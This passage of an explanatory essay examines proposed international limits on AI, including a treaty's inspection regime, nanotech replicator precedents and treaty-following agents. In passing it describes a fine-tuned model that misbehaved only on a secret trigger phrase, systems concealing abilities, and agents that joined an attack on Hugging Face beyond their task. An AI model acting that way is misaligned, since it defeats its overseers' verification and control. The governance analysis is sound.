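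*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute supports, is based on human interests. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The declaration opposes legal personhood for AI and adds that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". It also says developers must not design systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction".

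The declaration never uses the phrase "digital minds", though people sometimes describe it as a stand against creating them. That description comes from a forum post, *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, which argues that a sentient AI would deserve personhood, so developers who must avoid building AI that deserves personhood must also avoid building sentient AI. This is a natural reading, but someone who thinks personhood depends on responsibility or long-term plans could accept the personhood clause and still allow an AI with simple feelings.

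The post suggests that the real aim was to stop companies from blaming their AIs for harm, and argues that the law could do this without a rule about minds. It argues that a better case for a ban would resemble the case against human cloning, where the person who bears the consequences has no say. It also objects that a closed conference in New Orleans was the wrong place to decide, and that sentience might emerge in AI without anyone designing it.

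AI that became sentient by accident would be a serious problem for any treaty of this kind. Inspectors have no agreed test for consciousness, so they couldn't confirm that a system lacked it. At most, they could enforce a ban on research that openly aimed to create conscious AI.

### A precedent from nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, tried to write rules for self-replicating machines long before anyone could build them. Its guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, which grew out of a 1999 workshop, prohibit artificial replicators that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment and discourage designs that can evolve.

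The guidelines suggest ways to build this limit into the machine. A replicator might need a fuel or component that doesn't exist in nature, or it might work only while it receives instructions from outside. It could then copy itself in a factory but not in the wild. The nearest equivalent in software would be a model whose weights stay encrypted and run only on chips that receive a key from the developer. A copy on a stolen server would not run unless the thief or the model itself also got the key.

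This rule is better than a ban on all replication because inspectors can check a design for the missing ingredient. But the guidelines were voluntary, and nobody has tested them against a working nanomachine. Companies also lost no revenue by following them, since none had a replicator to sell. AI developers, by contrast, already earn a great deal of money from the general models they would have to redesign, and some have published weights that anyone can run without a key.

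### Whether inspectors could recognise a bounded system

Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much training a company has done, but they can't tell from the hardware what a system is for. The same data center could train a model that reads X-rays one month and a general agent the next.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. They measure the level of enrichment instead of trying to judge intentions. The MIRI agreement likewise presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. Purpose still matters for exemptions, since a developer qualifies for one by claiming to build something limited.

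Suppose two companies apply for a medical exemption. One trains a network from scratch on X-ray images. The other trains a very large language model on web text, trains it further on patient records, and sells it as a hospital assistant. The second may well be more useful, because medicine involves reading letters, explaining risks and arranging appointments. But it could also write software or plan a fraud if someone changed its instructions.

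Inspectors could tell these two apart by examining how the companies made them. Under the MIRI agreement, developers of monitored systems would have to hand over their training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. A network trained only on X-rays has had no chance to learn programming. Inspectors could also rerun all or part of the training to check that the declared data produced the finished system.

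Many useful products would fall between the two. A self-driving car may handle strange situations better if its developers train it partly on general text and video. An inspector would then have to decide how much general knowledge a driving system may have. Tests of the finished system would help, but they are better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out. New ways of prompting can reveal unexpected skills in an old model, and a system might conceal an ability or show it only in response to a secret phrase. One of Betley's fine-tuned models misbehaved only when given such a phrase.

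The four properties that people mean by "single purpose" differ greatly in how well inspectors could check them.

| Property | What inspectors could examine | How easily the owner could change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ability | Training data, code and tests | With difficulty, if the system was built narrow |
| Single final goal | No reliable evidence | Unknown |
| Limited remit | Permissions, connections and activity records | Within minutes |
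| Stopping point | Instructions and time limits | Within minutes |

A treaty could therefore reasonably exempt systems that developers build narrow from the start. It would have much less reason to exempt a general model because of its assigned task. The railway's timetable assistant might be perfectly safe as the railway uses it, but its task is limited by how the railway set it up, and another owner could give the same model a bank account and no time limit.

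To keep a system to its permitted purpose, inspectors would have to monitor how people use it after release. Scher and colleagues think this would be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model, and they are unsure how well it would work. Partly for this reason, they argue that governments should act early, before a dangerous general model exists and controlling training is no longer enough.

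### Objections to a worldwide limit

A cap on AI would affect countries differently. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, while smaller countries would lose control over their own research. A hospital group in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The companion draft is less strict, since a request would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

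The reply is that no agreement can work without the two leading powers, and that a small council can act quickly. Members would also keep their access to AI chips, while other countries would find them very hard to buy. Miotti proposes that members work together to share the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but leaves the details for later. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five of its 191 members keep nuclear weapons, which suggests that many countries will accept an unequal bargain. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. An AI treaty might fail because of a single such country.

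Governments that track chips and researchers would gain new powers, and some would abuse them. Scher and colleagues respond that building superintelligence would concentrate power far more. If it obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for someone who thinks it is fifty years away and would therefore expect decades of surveillance with little benefit.

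The risk of war is harder to answer. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. Evidence could also be misleading, because a state hiding a data center for military reasons might look exactly like one secretly training a superintelligence. The drafters argue that states which understood the danger would consider force with or without a treaty, and that inspections and published conditions would make a mistaken attack less likely. This argument is plausible for disputes between members but less convincing when the suspected state refuses inspectors.

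Halting development would also lead to more deaths if better AI would have found cures sooner. The exemptions for medical research and the continued use of existing models would reduce this harm, but people would still go without whatever only a more capable general system could do, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies accepting these losses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most gave a lower figure. The argument for a long halt would be much weaker if the chance of extinction were one in ten thousand.

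The drafters concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compared AI with nuclear weapons. AI is harder to restrict in one way, because its commercial value could be much greater. It should be easier in another, because a country gains an advantage from a nuclear weapon but would gain nothing from a superintelligence that killed its own people too. The second point would persuade only governments that expected to lose control of a superintelligence, and a government confident of keeping control would have a strong reason to cheat.

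Public opinion might help such a treaty. In a poll that the organisers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* published in March 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. But support for caution in general doesn't show that voters would accept the inspections, the limits on research or the risk of military action.

### AI agents that obey a treaty

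*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes to limit what governments' AI agents do instead of which ones they may build. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. For example, if the treaty protected power grids, the agent would refuse an official's order to break into another country's grid.

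Governments are reluctant to let foreign inspectors watch how they use AI, because inspectors could learn military secrets. Two governments would need to watch each other less if each could trust the other's AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They could agree, for example, that their agents would not conduct uncontrollably fast AI research, communicate in ways that people can't read, or help overthrow a government.

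The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. They could apply the ordinary rules of international law or follow the decisions of a special tribunal. The article would hold the government responsible for what its agents did, without giving the agents legal status. Each agent would be a little like the night watchman, but would police only itself.

The proposal depends on agents reliably keeping to their assigned tasks, and current agents are far from doing so. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face knowing that it was outside their task. An agent determined to finish a job might find a loophole in a treaty as readily as in a computer program, although the proposed design is meant to prevent this.

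Proving that a government had no other agents would also be hard. A state could show inspectors a thousand treaty-following agents and keep a hundred that weren't built to follow treaties in a military data center. Finding those would take the same search for hidden chips that a compute cap requires. Treaty-following AI could reduce the need to watch a government's declared agents, so it would work better alongside a cap than in place of one.

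### What governments have agreed so far

As of early October 2026, no treaty in force limits which AI systems anyone may build. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves each member to judge whether any uses of AI need a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose special risks and puts extra duties on their developers, but it doesn't forbid anyone to build them.

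The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. Axios and Reuters reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

MIRI's proposed path to its agreement begins with steps of roughly this size. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start to track its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that. The new incident channel resembles part of the second step, but the two governments have not committed to notifying each other before major training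 runs. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for a working international agreement by the end of 2026, which leaves less than three months.
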